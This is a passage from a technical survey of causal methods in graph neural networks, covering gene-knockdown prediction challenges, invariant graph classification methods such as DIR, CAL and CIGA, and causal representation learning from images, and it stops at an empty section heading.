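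How much a graph helps also depends on the task. *GPerturb*, a statistical model that uses no gene graph, reached correlations comparable to those of GEARS on the 131 activated pairs. A graph should help most when the training data contain nothing about the target gene.

*A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025*, a post on Eric Kernfeld's blog, concludes that network models built to represent mechanisms rather than similarity "currently don't work" for predicting detailed outcomes of new perturbations. One reason it gives is that RNA measurements miss most layers of gene regulation. In a causal graph, this means that most of the variables on the paths between genes are hidden.

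### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run an annual competition on this task since 2025. For the first competition, it measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells under 300 CRISPRi knockdowns and gave participants part of the data for training. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the three metrics used to score predictions. One tested whether the prediction for a knockdown was closer to that knockdown's measured result than to the results of other knockdowns. Another tested whether the prediction identified the genes that changed, and the third was the mean absolute error across all genes.

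Almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. The rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics and made clear progress on them, though one of these could be raised simply by making the predicted changes larger. The winning team, from BioMap Research, had found that purely AI-based approaches didn't consistently beat statistical baselines, so it gave its network extra inputs, such as how often each gene responds to a knockdown. A regression model entered by the company Turbine came 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). None of the prize-winning models, as Arc describes them, uses a GNN on a gene graph.

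The second competition was harder because participants had to predict the effects of knockdowns in cell lines for which they were given data only from undisturbed cells (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). They could train on any other data, and most of the 300 target genes already had public measurements in some other cell line. The difficulty was predicting how a known effect would carry over to a new kind of cell.

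Illumina (2026), the sequencing company, won with the help of its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers knockdowns in more than 200 cell lines. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives Illumina's score as 0.4399, against 0.3348 for second place and 0.3263 for third. Two independent researchers came second using a collection of 222 public datasets and no pretrained foundation model. Xaira Therapeutics came third. Its foundation model had been trained on more than 37 million cells, but the team combined the model's output with measured knockdowns and corrected the result statistically. All of the top five started from measurements in other cells and adjusted them, much like the linear model that had won in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' test.

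Arc's analysis of the entries found weaknesses in this approach. The ten best models on the validation data predicted responses to the same knockdown that were too similar across cell lines, with a similarity of 0.77–0.89 compared with 0.55 for the measured responses. The models had learned much less about how cells differ than about what they have in common. They also predicted too many changes. A typical knockdown in the validation data significantly changed 22–44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, who sits on Arc's AI advisory committee, said that the models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

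A more recent model predicts responses clearly better than the average does. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, trained a language model on 564 million cells and fine-tuned it on 15,905 perturbations, including drugs as well as knockdowns. CellGemma predicts how a response deviates from the average response, so it doesn't use its capacity on the part that responses share. Across 32 held-out settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal in the genes' changes, against 33% for the average and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. The researchers then used it to search for compounds that make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Some of the compounds it suggested worked in the laboratory, though not equally in all cell lines.

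As of December 2026, models can predict the effect of switching off a gene better than simply predicting the average response. The evidence suggests that this improvement comes from scale, data from interventions and a training target that removes the shared response. There is not yet evidence that using a causal graph helps.

### CausalBench: looking for the arrows

Researchers could also use Perturb-seq data to find the causal graph itself. *CausalBench* (2022), a benchmark by Chevalley and colleagues, tests how well methods recover gene networks from more than 400,000 cells with a perturbed gene. Nobody knows the true network, so the benchmark compares each method's graph with the measured effects. If the graph has an arrow from gene A to gene B, the activity of B should differ between cells with A knocked down and control cells, and a larger difference gives a better score. A second metric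 penalises methods for leaving out pairs in which knocking down one gene changes the activity of the other.

Knockdowns should make the task much easier than it was with the patient records, where reversing an arrow left the data unchanged. If knocking down A changes B but knocking down B does not change A, then A is upstream of B. Yet methods that used the interventional data did not outperform methods that ignored it, and methods derived from causal theory did not outperform other methods. The results had been different on simulated data.

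The benchmark doesn't show why. The data contain information about direction, so the methods must be partly at fault, and some of them were built for far fewer variables. Gene networks also contain feedback loops, which methods such as NOTEARS exclude by design. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for methods that make better use of the perturbations. The winning entries improved considerably on earlier methods.

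Even a perfect score would not guarantee a correct causal graph. If A affects B only through a third gene, knocking down A still changes B, so an arrow from A to B raises the score even though the correct graph has no such arrow. This error hardly matters for predicting the effect of a single knockdown, but it does matter for predicting the effect of intervening on two genes at once, because A no longer affects B if the third gene is held constant.

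### How a causal graph could prove better than a similarity graph

The fairest test would train the same network on the same data with a causal graph, the Gene Ontology graph, a random graph with equally many edges, and no graph. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* comes close with some of its baselines, which give the same regression method gene vectors from different sources, such as STRING and the pathway database Reactome. The held-out knockdowns must not have been used to build any of the graphs, or the causal graph would perform best because it already contained the answers.

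The score has to leave out the average response. The most informative genes are those for which the graphs make different predictions. In the earlier example, A activates C and B represses it. A similarity graph that links A and B predicts that knocking down B will lower C, whereas a causal graph with signs on its arrows predicts that C will rise. The graphs also disagree about co-expressed genes with a common regulator, because the causal graph predicts that knocking down one will leave the other unchanged.

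Reversing all the arrows would be another easy check. If the predictions are just as accurate, the network has been using the arrows only as a sign that two genes are related.

New cell types are the hardest and most useful test. Suppose A affects C only through a gene D that some cell type doesn't use. A causal graph then predicts that knocking down A will not affect C in those cells, which a measurement from another cell line could not reveal. If a model predicted such cases correctly, the predicted similarity between cell lines would fall from 0.77–0.89 towards the measured 0.55. Random errors would also lower the similarity, so the predicted differences would have to match the measured ones gene by gene.

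## Classifying molecules and other whole graphs when the training data misleads

A graph classifier predicts one label for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. Causal ideas are relevant because the classifier may learn to rely on features that accompany the label in the training data but don't cause it. Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, give the example of molecules that are mutagenic because of a nitro group, where most of the mutagenic molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings. A GNN that uses the rings to predict mutagenicity does well on similar data but misclassifies harmless molecules that contain rings. The rings are called a spurious feature, and the difference between the training data and the new data is called a distribution shift.

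### A whole graph as one node

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, draw a causal graph for such datasets. C is the part of the input graph that determines the label Y, S is the rest of it, and G is the complete input graph. If we add the environment E, meaning the source of the data, such as a laboratory or a database, one version of the causal graph is

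C → Y, C → G ← S, C → S ← E

The relational graph that the GNN receives, with all the molecule's atoms and bonds, is a single value of the node G in the causal graph. A chemical bond is therefore not a causal arrow.

S has no arrow to Y, but the path S ← C → Y makes them correlated, and E affects how strong the correlation is. Wu and colleagues also allow C and S to be independent or to share a common cause. In every version, Y is independent of S once C is known.

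Their synthetic benchmark, Spurious-Motif, follows this causal graph. Each input graph consists of a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) attached to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the motif alone determines the label. In the training data, each motif comes with its own matching base with probability b and with each of the other two bases with probability (1 − b)/2. With b = 0.9, 3,000 training graphs would look like this:

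| Motif (label) | Tree | Ladder | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| House | 50 | 900 | 50 |
| Crane | 50 | 50 | 900 |

A classifier that uses only the base gets 2,700 of the 3,000 right, or 90%. In the test data, the bases are attached at random, which is an intervention on S. Each base then appears equally often with each motif, so the same classifier gets 33%. A classifier that uses the motif gets 100% on both.

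The training data contain the information needed to find the right rule. The base points to the wrong label in 300 of the 3,000 graphs, and a network would have to use the motif to fit those too. But the base alone gives the right label for the other 2,700, so a network may learn to rely on it instead.

### The invariance principle

Most remedies build on an idea from *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015). If a model predicts an outcome from its causes, its accuracy should not change when someone intervenes on other variables or when the setting changes. The method therefore collects every model whose accuracy stays the same across several settings. This collection contains the causal model with high probability, so a variable that appears in every collected model is probably a cause.

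Suppose one laboratory supplies Spurious-Motif graphs with b = 0.9 and another with b = 0.7. A graph with a ladder base then has the label "house" with probability 0.9 in the first set and 0.7 in the second. A graph with a house motif has that label with probability 1 in both, so only the motif passes the test. If both laboratories had b = 0.9, the base would pass too.

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the principle into a training objective for neural networks. A network Φ first computes a representation of the input, and a classifier w then predicts the label from it. The objective is

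minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. If Φ keeps only the base, the best w gives the matching motif a probability of 0.9 in one laboratory's data and 0.7 in the other's, so no single w is best in both. This holds only if the loss depends on the predicted probabilities, as cross-entropy does. If the loss only counted wrong answers, guessing the matching motif would be best in both, and the condition would not rule out a Φ that keeps only the base.

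The constraint is generally too hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), their main guarantee for new environments applies only when Φ and w are both linear and the training environments are diverse enough.

### Looking for the part that causes the label

Most graph datasets don't record which environment each graph came from, so the best-known methods for graphs try to split each graph into C and S without that information.

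**DIR.** Wu and colleagues' method, Discovering Invariant Rationales, creates artificial environments by recombining parts of different graphs:

1. A GNN gives every edge a score, and the highest-scoring edges, for example the top 40%, become the estimated C. The remaining edges become the estimated S.
2. The method stores the estimated S of every graph and pairs each estimated C with stored parts from other graphs.
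3. A second GNN and two classifiers make one prediction from C and another from S. The prediction from S rescales the one from C.
4. After training, the method uses only the prediction from C.

The objective is

minimise E_s[R(do(S = s))] + λ · Var_s[R(do(S = s))]

where R(do(S = s)) is the average loss when every graph has the same part s, and λ sets the weight of the variance. A separate loss trains the classifier for S without changing the rest of the network. Wu and colleagues prove that the true C satisfies this principle, and that it can be recovered if a uniqueness condition holds.

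The do() in the formula applies to whatever the network selects as S. If the network mistakenly selected the base as C, the recombination would exchange motifs. Each pair keeps its original label, so the base would still match 90% of the labels whichever motif replaced the old one, and its accuracy would look stable. In Spurious-Motif, the objective can still favour the motif because only the motif predicts the label perfectly.

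**Causal attention learning (CAL).** Sui and colleagues' method uses soft weights instead of a hard cut. Each node and edge belongs partly to the "causal" graph and partly to the "trivial" one, with weights that add up to 1. The objective has three terms:

L = L_sup + λ₁ · L_unif + λ₂ · L_caus

L_sup is the usual classification loss for the causal graph. L_unif pushes the prediction from the trivial graph towards equal probabilities for all labels. For L_caus, the method combines each causal representation with trivial representations from other graphs, and the loss penalizes predictions that don't match the label of the graph the causal representation came from. The method combines vectors because joining pieces of real molecules could break chemical rules, such as the number of bonds an atom can have.

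Sui and colleagues derive L_caus from backdoor adjustment, P(Y | do(C)) = Σ_s P(Y | C, s) · P(s). Their causal graph differs from Wu and colleagues' and has the edges C ← G → S, C → R ← S and R → Y, where R is the network's representation and Y is its prediction. It describes how a network computes its answer rather than how a molecule comes to be mutagenic. They call S a confounder, though the common cause in their graph is G. Adjusting for S still blocks the backdoor path from C to Y, which runs through G and S.

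The same adjustment makes no difference in Wu and colleagues' graph, because the label depends only on C. P(Y | C, s) equals P(Y | C) for every s, so the sum is P(Y | C). L_caus therefore serves to discourage the network from using S, unlike the adjustment for severity in the hospital example, which corrected a biased estimate of an effect.

**CIGA.** Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, compare graphs that have the same label. Their method, CIGA, looks for a subgraph Ĉ that solves

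maximise I(Ĉ; Y), where Ĉ must also maximise I(Ĉ; C̃ | Y)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and C̃ is the subgraph that the same network extracts from another graph with the same label. In practice, a contrastive loss makes subgraphs similar if their graphs share a label and dissimilar if they don't. One version requires knowing the size of the true C. Another removes this requirement by also training the leftover part to predict the label, provided that it predicts less well than Ĉ.

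In Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9, two graphs with the same label always share a motif, but they share a base with probability 0.9² + 2 × 0.05² ≈ 0.82. Two graphs with different labels never share a motif, but they share a base with probability about 0.09. The motif therefore separates same-label pairs from different-label pairs more clearly than the base does.

### When the spurious part predicts better

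All three methods have an easier task when C determines the label completely. Suppose instead that there are two labels, and that the motif agrees with the label 70% of the time and the base agrees with it 90% of the time in training, independently of each other given the label. The motif and base then disagree in 34% of training graphs, and the base is right in 79% of those (0.27/0.34). Ordinary training should therefore follow the base, and more data from the same source would not change this. CIGA's comparison goes wrong too, because two graphs with the same label now have the same motif with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and the same base with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

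*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) reports that CIGA, GREA and GIL did well when the invariant part of a graph was the better predictor of its label and much worse when the spurious part was.

They also prove that no method can reliably find the invariant part by inferring or generating environments unless it makes further assumptions. Two invented worlds show why:

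| Agreement with the label | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 80% in all data | 90% in half the data, 70% in the other half |
| Base | 90% in half the data, 70% in the other half | 80% in all data |

The motif is the invariant part in world 1, and the base is the invariant part in world 2. If nobody recorded which half each graph came from, the two training sets are identical. In both worlds, motif and base both agree with the label in 64% of graphs, only the motif agrees in 16%, only the base agrees in 16%, and neither agrees in 4%. Any algorithm must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, and that answer is wrong in one of them. Sorting the graphs into guessed environments first, or making new graphs by recombining parts, doesn't help, because the algorithm would do the same thing in both worlds. Recording which half each graph came from would solve the problem.

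Chen, Bian and colleagues assume that the spurious part's link with the label varies enough, and that the same part is the better predictor in every training environment. The second assumption excludes both worlds in the table. Their method, GALA, first trains an assistant model that is likely to rely on the spurious part. It then divides the graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it misclassifies, and looks for what same-label graphs in the two groups have in common. If the assistant relies on the base, the two groups have different bases, so what they share is the motif. GALA averaged 79% accuracy over four mixtures of invariant and spurious strength, and improved on CIGA by up to 30% in the mixture with strengths of 0.7 and 0.9. However, the user has to choose an assistant that relies on the spurious part, because one that relied on the motif would lead GALA to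 select the base.

### What the benchmarks found

The *GOOD* benchmark (Gui et al., 2022) tests whether such methods help on a wider range of data. It divides graph datasets by a property such as molecule size and distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, while in a concept shift only that probability changes. Spurious-Motif has a covariate shift by this definition, because the motif determines the label in both the training and the test data.

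Gui and colleagues compared ten methods and found that ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, was often competitive with the specialised ones. The results also depended on the kind of shift. On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV and split by size, DIR did better than the other methods under concept shift but failed under covariate shift. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that Gui and colleagues' benchmark can create its shifts properly only in synthetic graphs or by adding synthetic features to real ones.

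A later paper, *Causal integration in graph neural networks toward enhanced classification* (Job, Tao and colleagues, 2025), tested nine GNNs on seven datasets and reports that the causal versions "consistently outperform" the ordinary ones in classifying whole graphs. The table compares three standard GNN designs (GCN, GAT and GIN) with and without CAL. It shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding CAL on each of the five datasets in which the task is to classify whole graphs. NCI1 and Mutag contain molecules, Proteins contains proteins, IMDB-B contains networks of actors and Reddit-B contains online discussions.

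| Design | NCI1 | Proteins | Mutag | IMDB-B | Reddit-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | +0.39 | −0.18 | −5.42 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| GAT | +0.95 | +0.54 | −3.16 | +1.20 | +0.45 |
| GIN | −0.08 | −1.53 | −13.28 | +0.10 | +0.90 |

CAL improved accuracy in 7 of the 15 comparisons. The largest gain was 1.2 points and the largest loss 13.3. The best evidence for the claim is that GAT did better with CAL on four of the five datasets, but its average change was zero because of the loss on Mutag. Mutag has only 188 molecules, so its results are noisy. Job and colleagues also trained every model for 20 passes through the data instead of the 100 in the original CAL study, which may have hurt the more complicated models. On the other two datasets, which involve classifying papers in a citation network, CAL gained at most half a point on one and lost 1.8 to 3.6 points on the other.

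The results provide little evidence of how CAL would perform after a distribution shift. Job and colleagues divided each dataset into five random parts and tested on each part in turn, so the training and test graphs came from the same distribution. A shortcut that works in training works equally well in such a test, so a method gains nothing by avoiding it.

Avoiding shortcuts can also have a cost when there are none. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Causal Relationships Learning in Graph Neural Networks*, generated graphs without any spurious part and compared ordinary training with several causal methods at three levels of random noise:

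| Method | No noise | Some noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.3% | 35.2% | 24.9% |
| DIR | 46.8% | 36.4% | 27.5% |
| CIGA | 43.2% | 26.4% | 24.5% |
| DISC | 45.6% | 38.4% | 26.8% |

DISC is another method that separates causal from spurious subgraphs. DIR and DISC did slightly worse than ordinary training when there was no noise and slightly better when there was. CIGA did worse than ordinary training throughout, by almost nine points at the middle noise level. The same study found that DIR helped when the graphs contained spurious parts, by an amount that depended on how strongly those parts were correlated with the causal ones.

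### Can a subgraph be a variable?

All of these methods treat "the causal subgraph" as a single variable, although it may contain dozens of nodes and edges. The survey *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (Jiang, Liu and Xiong, 2023) lists the difficulty of specifying causal variables from graph data among the field's main challenges. Hang Gao and several new co-authors based an objection on this problem in April 2026.

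Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference in Graph*, argue that merging many nodes and edges into one variable can violate two assumptions of causal inference. The causal Markov assumption is that, without hidden common causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect once its direct causes are known. The faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no independencies beyond those that follow from the Markov assumption. Proposition 1 states that after merging, it is "in certain cases" impossible to build a causal model that satisfies both. The introduction says that merging "inevitably" violates them, which is stronger than the proposition proves.

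The proof is a counterexample. Suppose a and b belong to one merged variable, c and d to another, a affects c, and d affects b. Each merged variable then affects the other, so an arrow in one direction omits one of the two effects, and arrows in both directions make a cycle. If a third merged variable has the same two-way relation with the second, the first and third can remain dependent even when all their supposed common causes are known, which violates the Markov assumption. The argument about faithfulness is less convincing. It assumes that a and b are independent, but they are inside the same merged variable, and the merged causal graph does not represent relations within a variable.

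This problem can cause DIR and CAL to train on wrong labels. Suppose C consists of a motif's shape (a) and atom types (b), and S consists of the base's size (c) and type (d). If the base's type affects the motif's atom types, and these affect the label, replacing the base could change the label. DIR and CAL would still train on the recombined pair with its old label.

Real molecules may well behave like this. According to Job and colleagues, the Mutag dataset consists of nitroaromatic compounds, so every molecule has both a nitro group and an aromatic ring. The presence of either therefore cannot separate the mutagenic molecules from the rest. The label must depend on something finer, such as the number of rings or how the groups are arranged, so we can't cleanly divide the molecules into a causal nitro group and an irrelevant ring.

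### The price of not merging

The alternative is to treat every node and edge as its own variable. Gao and colleagues show that this would be expensive. If each experiment sets one variable, the number needed to learn all the causal relationships is at least

⌈(n − r)/2⌉

where n is the number of distinct variables, including the labels. The number r counts the maximal cliques, which are the largest groups of variables in which every pair has a direct link, within those parts of the causal graph where observational data don't settle the directions. They take the smallest value of this expression over all causal graphs that the data can't distinguish from the true one. If an experiment can set k variables at once, the bound is of order (n/k) · log log k.

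For Citeseer, a network of about 3,300 scientific papers, Gao and colleagues put the requirement at several thousand interventions. That figure depends heavily on r, the number of cliques. If 100 variables are all directly linked, there is one clique and the bound is 50. If they form a chain, there are 99 cliques and the bound is 1, because intervening on the first variable orients every link. The bound is therefore high only when the variables are densely connected. It also applies to finding the whole causal graph, whereas a classifier only needs to know which variables cause the label.

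Theorem 4 gives two conditions under which merging is safe:

1. A merged variable that directly causes the label must not contain both a cause and an effect of some other variable.
2. Variables that directly cause the label must not be merged with variables that don't.

Checking either condition requires already knowing part of the causal graph. DIR can easily violate the second one because it keeps a fixed share of the edges. If it keeps 40% and the motif makes up only 10% of a graph's edges, at least three quarters of the part it treats as causal comes from the base.

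To test the theory, Gao and colleagues built synthetic datasets that imitate molecules and citation networks. The molecular one joins 26 chemical motifs, such as a benzene ring, with 15 kinds of connecting structure. Adding spurious parts lowered the accuracy of six GNNs, and replacing those parts with one fixed piece of graph restored it almost fully. The researchers knew which parts were spurious, so the experiment shows that this replacement works when the causal and spurious parts are correctly separated. When they deliberately moved some of the spurious parts into the causal variable, accuracy fell further as the share grew. The decline was smaller on Spurious-Motif than on the imitation molecules and citation networks, which suggests that results on that simple benchmark underestimate the harm from such errors.

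In another experiment, networks trained only on graphs without spurious parts did well on similar test graphs, but their accuracy fell sharply when the test graphs contained 70% extraneous material. Training on clean data had not taught them to ignore parts they had never seen.

The next table compares accuracy on three of the datasets. The second column uses a version of Spurious-Motif with more realistic molecular motifs. The third uses ENZYMES, a real dataset of proteins in six classes, where random guessing would be about 17% accurate. CaNet is a causal method from 2024 that estimates environments.

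| Method | Imitation molecules | Spurious-Motif with molecular motifs | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 40.0% | 19.5% | 24.7% |
| GIN | 50.5% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| DIR | 49.0% | 63.0% | 42.7% |
| CaNet | 52.2% | 45.0% | 17.0% |

DIR has a large advantage in the last two columns but none over GIN in the first. CaNet is best on the imitation molecules but no better than guessing on ENZYMES. A causal method can therefore have a large advantage on real proteins, but which one does, and whether it beats a plain GNN, varies with the dataset.

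REC, the remedy Gao and colleagues propose, multiplies each node's features by a learned number between 0 and 1, which lets the network suppress unneeded nodes without identifying a causal subgraph. Adding REC raised average accuracy in 41 of 42 combinations of method and dataset, including for plain GNNs, though many of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Simplifying the input seems to help whether or not the simplification has a causal justification.

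### Causal words without causal tests

In their review of GNNs in healthcare, Mesinovic and colleagues use the term "causal-washing" for describing methods in causal terms without the evidence that causal claims require. Some researchers refer to causal discovery or causal representations but never estimate the effect of an intervention or ask whether it is identifiable. Others offer only predictive accuracy as evidence, or leave out the assumptions their claims depend on.

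The review proposes three tiers of evidence. Tier 1 methods use causal ideas in their design but make no causal claims. Tier 2 methods estimate causal quantities under stated assumptions and agree with existing knowledge. Tier 3 is for claims to have discovered a new causal relationship, which require a plausible mechanism, replication in at least two independent groups of patients, experiments or prospective studies, and an analysis of how much hidden confounding would overturn the result. Mesinovic and colleagues place DIR and CAL in tiers 1 to 2.

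*Optimizing Graph Causal Classification Models* (Job, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses causal vocabulary loosely. Its network, CCAGNN, divides features into causal and non-causal ones with a learned gate. It then makes "counterfactuals" by shuffling the causal features among examples and combining them with the original non-causal ones. This may be a useful way to vary the training data, but it doesn't produce counterfactuals in the sense used for VACA, because CCAGNN never infers the background variables of a particular case. Nor does anything guarantee that the features the gate classifies as causal cause the label.

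Restricting a model to the true causes can make it less accurate, even when those causes are known. Mesinovic and colleagues describe an evaluation of 16 prediction tasks in healthcare, employment, education and social policy. Models that used all available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both on familiar data and in new environments. In simulations, the models restricted to causal features were more accurate only after a substantial shift. The earlier example, with a 70% reliable motif and a 90% reliable base, shows why. A classifier that follows the base is more accurate than one that follows the motif until the base's agreement with the label falls below 70%.

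Chemists could test a causal claim about a molecular classifier by experiment. If the network attributes mutagenicity to a group of atoms, they could make versions of the molecule with and without that group and run the bacterial test on both. The benchmarks instead report accuracy on a held-out dataset. Higher accuracy is much weaker evidence for the causal claim, because a classifier can improve by relying on a different shortcut that also happens to work on the shifted data.

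## Learning the nodes from images: tests on a light tunnel

Almost every causal graph so far had nodes that somebody chose beforehand, such as the columns of a hospital's records or a list of genes. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and none of them is a useful variable for a causal graph, because editing a pixel changes nothing in the scene. Causal representation learning tries to find the variables of a causal graph, and sometimes its arrows, from raw data such as images.

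Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) set out the programme in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. They assume that a few hidden factors, related by an SCM, produce the observations through a mixing function. For a photograph, the mixing function is everything that turns the scene into pixels, including the lighting and the lens. They also assume that the mechanisms are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others, and changing one leaves the others unchanged, as in any SCM. Finally, they hypothesise that small differences between datasets usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. Moving a lamp changes one mechanism but nearly every pixel, so a description in which only one thing changes is probably closer to the real variables.

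### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose each image shows a ball, and its horizontal position z₁ and vertical position z₂ are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A method that has learned the right factors would output z₁ and z₂. Another method might output the position along the two diagonals:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These are the original axes rotated by 45 degrees. Since a² + b² = z₁² + z₂², and the joint density depends only on that sum, a and b are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that first rotates the axes back and then draws the ball produces the same images. So no number of images can show which pair is right, even though moving the ball sideways changes one factor in the first pair and both in the second.

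Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is not limited to the normal distribution. For any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many transformations mix all the factors completely yet leave their joint distribution unchanged. With uniform factors, for example, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back.

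They also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image datasets. The methods made the sampled hidden variables uncorrelated, as intended, but the diagonal coordinates are uncorrelated too. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. The theorem does not rule out methods that make further assumptions about the data, but those assumptions have to be right.

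### What interventions, pairs and sequences add

Suppose a fan blows the ball to the right, which shifts the average of z₁ by 2. On the diagonal axes, a shifts by 1.41 and b by −1.41. If we know that the fan changed only one factor, we can rule out the diagonal axes, because both a and b shifted. A second dataset, in which something shifts only the vertical position, determines the other axis.

Paired images provide even more information. If one photograph shows the ball at (0.3, 1.1) before the fan starts and another shows it at (1.5, 1.1) afterwards, the vertical position stays the same, but both diagonal coordinates change, from (0.99, 0.57) to (1.84, −0.28). Such pairs are counterfactual, since they show one situation with and without a change, and they are hard to obtain outside a laboratory. Artificial pairs are easy to make by cropping or recolouring an image. *Self-Supervised Learning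 with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) analyses this practice as a way to separate what the alterations leave unchanged from what they change. Recordings of the same event by different sensors can also serve as a pair.

Video is a third source, especially if someone has recorded which factor was disturbed at each moment. Each frame gives evidence about the next, and the arrows run forward in time, as they did for the particles on springs.

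### A theorem about interventions

Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove that interventions can be enough even if the mechanisms and the mixing function may have any smooth form. Their theorem for n factors makes these assumptions:

1. The factors follow an SCM without cycles or hidden confounders, and n is known.
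2. The factors satisfy the faithfulness assumption, so they have no accidental independencies.
3. The mixing function is the same in all datasets, has no noise, and is smooth and invertible, so each observation corresponds to exactly one set of factor values.
4. Each dataset comes from an intervention on a single factor, and the intervention is perfect, meaning that it removes the influence of the factor's parents.
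5. For every factor there are two datasets with different interventions on it. We know which datasets form a pair, but not which factor they target.
6. All densities are smooth and positive everywhere, and the ratio of the two intervened densities of a factor always rises or always falls as the factor increases.

Under these conditions, any solution that satisfies the same assumptions and reproduces all the datasets has the right factors and arrows, up to relabelling and a smooth invertible rescaling of each factor. The factors are then called recoverable (many papers say "identifiable").

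The proof compares how common the same image is in the two datasets of a pair. Both datasets share the mixing function and all the mechanisms except the one for the targeted factor vᵢ, so everything else cancels when we divide one density by the other. The candidate solution must give the same ratio, and in that solution it depends only on the one learned factor zⱼ that the solution treats as the target:

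q(zⱼ)/q′(zⱼ) = p(vᵢ)/p′(vᵢ)

If we change any other learned factor while holding zⱼ fixed, the left side doesn't change, so the right side can't either. By assumption 6, vᵢ must then stay the same. Each true factor therefore depends on only one learned factor, which rules out the diagonals.

In the fan example, suppose the horizontal position v has mean 0 in one dataset and mean 2 in the other, with variance 1 in both. The ratio of the first density to the second is e^(2 − 2v). An image with the ball at v = 1 is equally common in both datasets, and one with the ball at v = 0 is about 7.4 times as common in the first. The ratio is enough to work out the horizontal position, even for someone who doesn't know what the picture shows.

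The interventions also determine the arrows. Intervening on a factor does not remove its effects on other factors, so a candidate graph that lacks one of those arrows implies an independence that does not hold in the data.

Assumption 4 is needed because a model can otherwise replace a cause and its effect with their noise terms. Let V₁ := U₁ and V₂ := V₁ + U₂. If the interventions change only the distributions of U₁ and U₂, a model with U₁ and U₂ as its factors and no arrow between them fits as well as the true model. A perfect intervention on V₂ makes V₂ independent of V₁. The second factor in the alternative model, V₂ − V₁, then becomes correlated with the first, V₁, which a model with no arrow between them cannot account for.

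When there are only two hidden variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues need one intervention on each, a dataset without interventions, and a condition that rules out numerical coincidences. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, also need at most one intervention per hidden variable. They don't assume that the number of hidden variables is known, but they focus on recovering the graph rather than the variables' values.

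Because of rescaling, a method that returns some unknown function of the ball's position can't predict in centimetres where the fan will push the ball. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that the strength of each arrow, measured by how much the joint distribution changes when that arrow is cut, is the same in every equivalent solution. Their experiments confirmed the theory on simulated systems with two or three factors, but each "image" in the two-factor tests was only two numbers. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a training procedure that finds the best solution.

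### How CITRIS works

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) takes a sequence of images and, for each time step, a list of zeros and ones that records which factors were intervened on. It assumes that each factor depends only on factors at the previous step, so no factor affects another within the same frame. A factor may be a vector, such as a position in three dimensions.

CITRIS is a variational autoencoder, like iVGAE and VACA, and training goes through these steps:

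1. The encoder turns each image into a list of hidden numbers, usually more of them than there are factors.
2. A learned assignment puts each hidden number into the group of one factor, or into a leftover group for whatever belongs to none of them.
3. For each group, a network predicts the distribution of its next values from all the hidden numbers at the current step. It also learns whether there was an intervention on that group's factor, but not whether there was one on any other.
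4. The decoder reconstructs the next image from the hidden numbers.
5. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises encodings that differ from the predictions in step 3.

The third step separates the variables. Suppose someone sets a lamp's red brightness to a random value, and the encoder has stored some of the information about red brightness in the group for blue. The network for blue doesn't receive the intervention on red as input, so its prediction will be wrong whenever somebody changes red. Moving that information to the red group reduces the penalty. Each intervention changes one mechanism, and CITRIS looks for the encoding in which only one prediction needs to change.

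### The light tunnel

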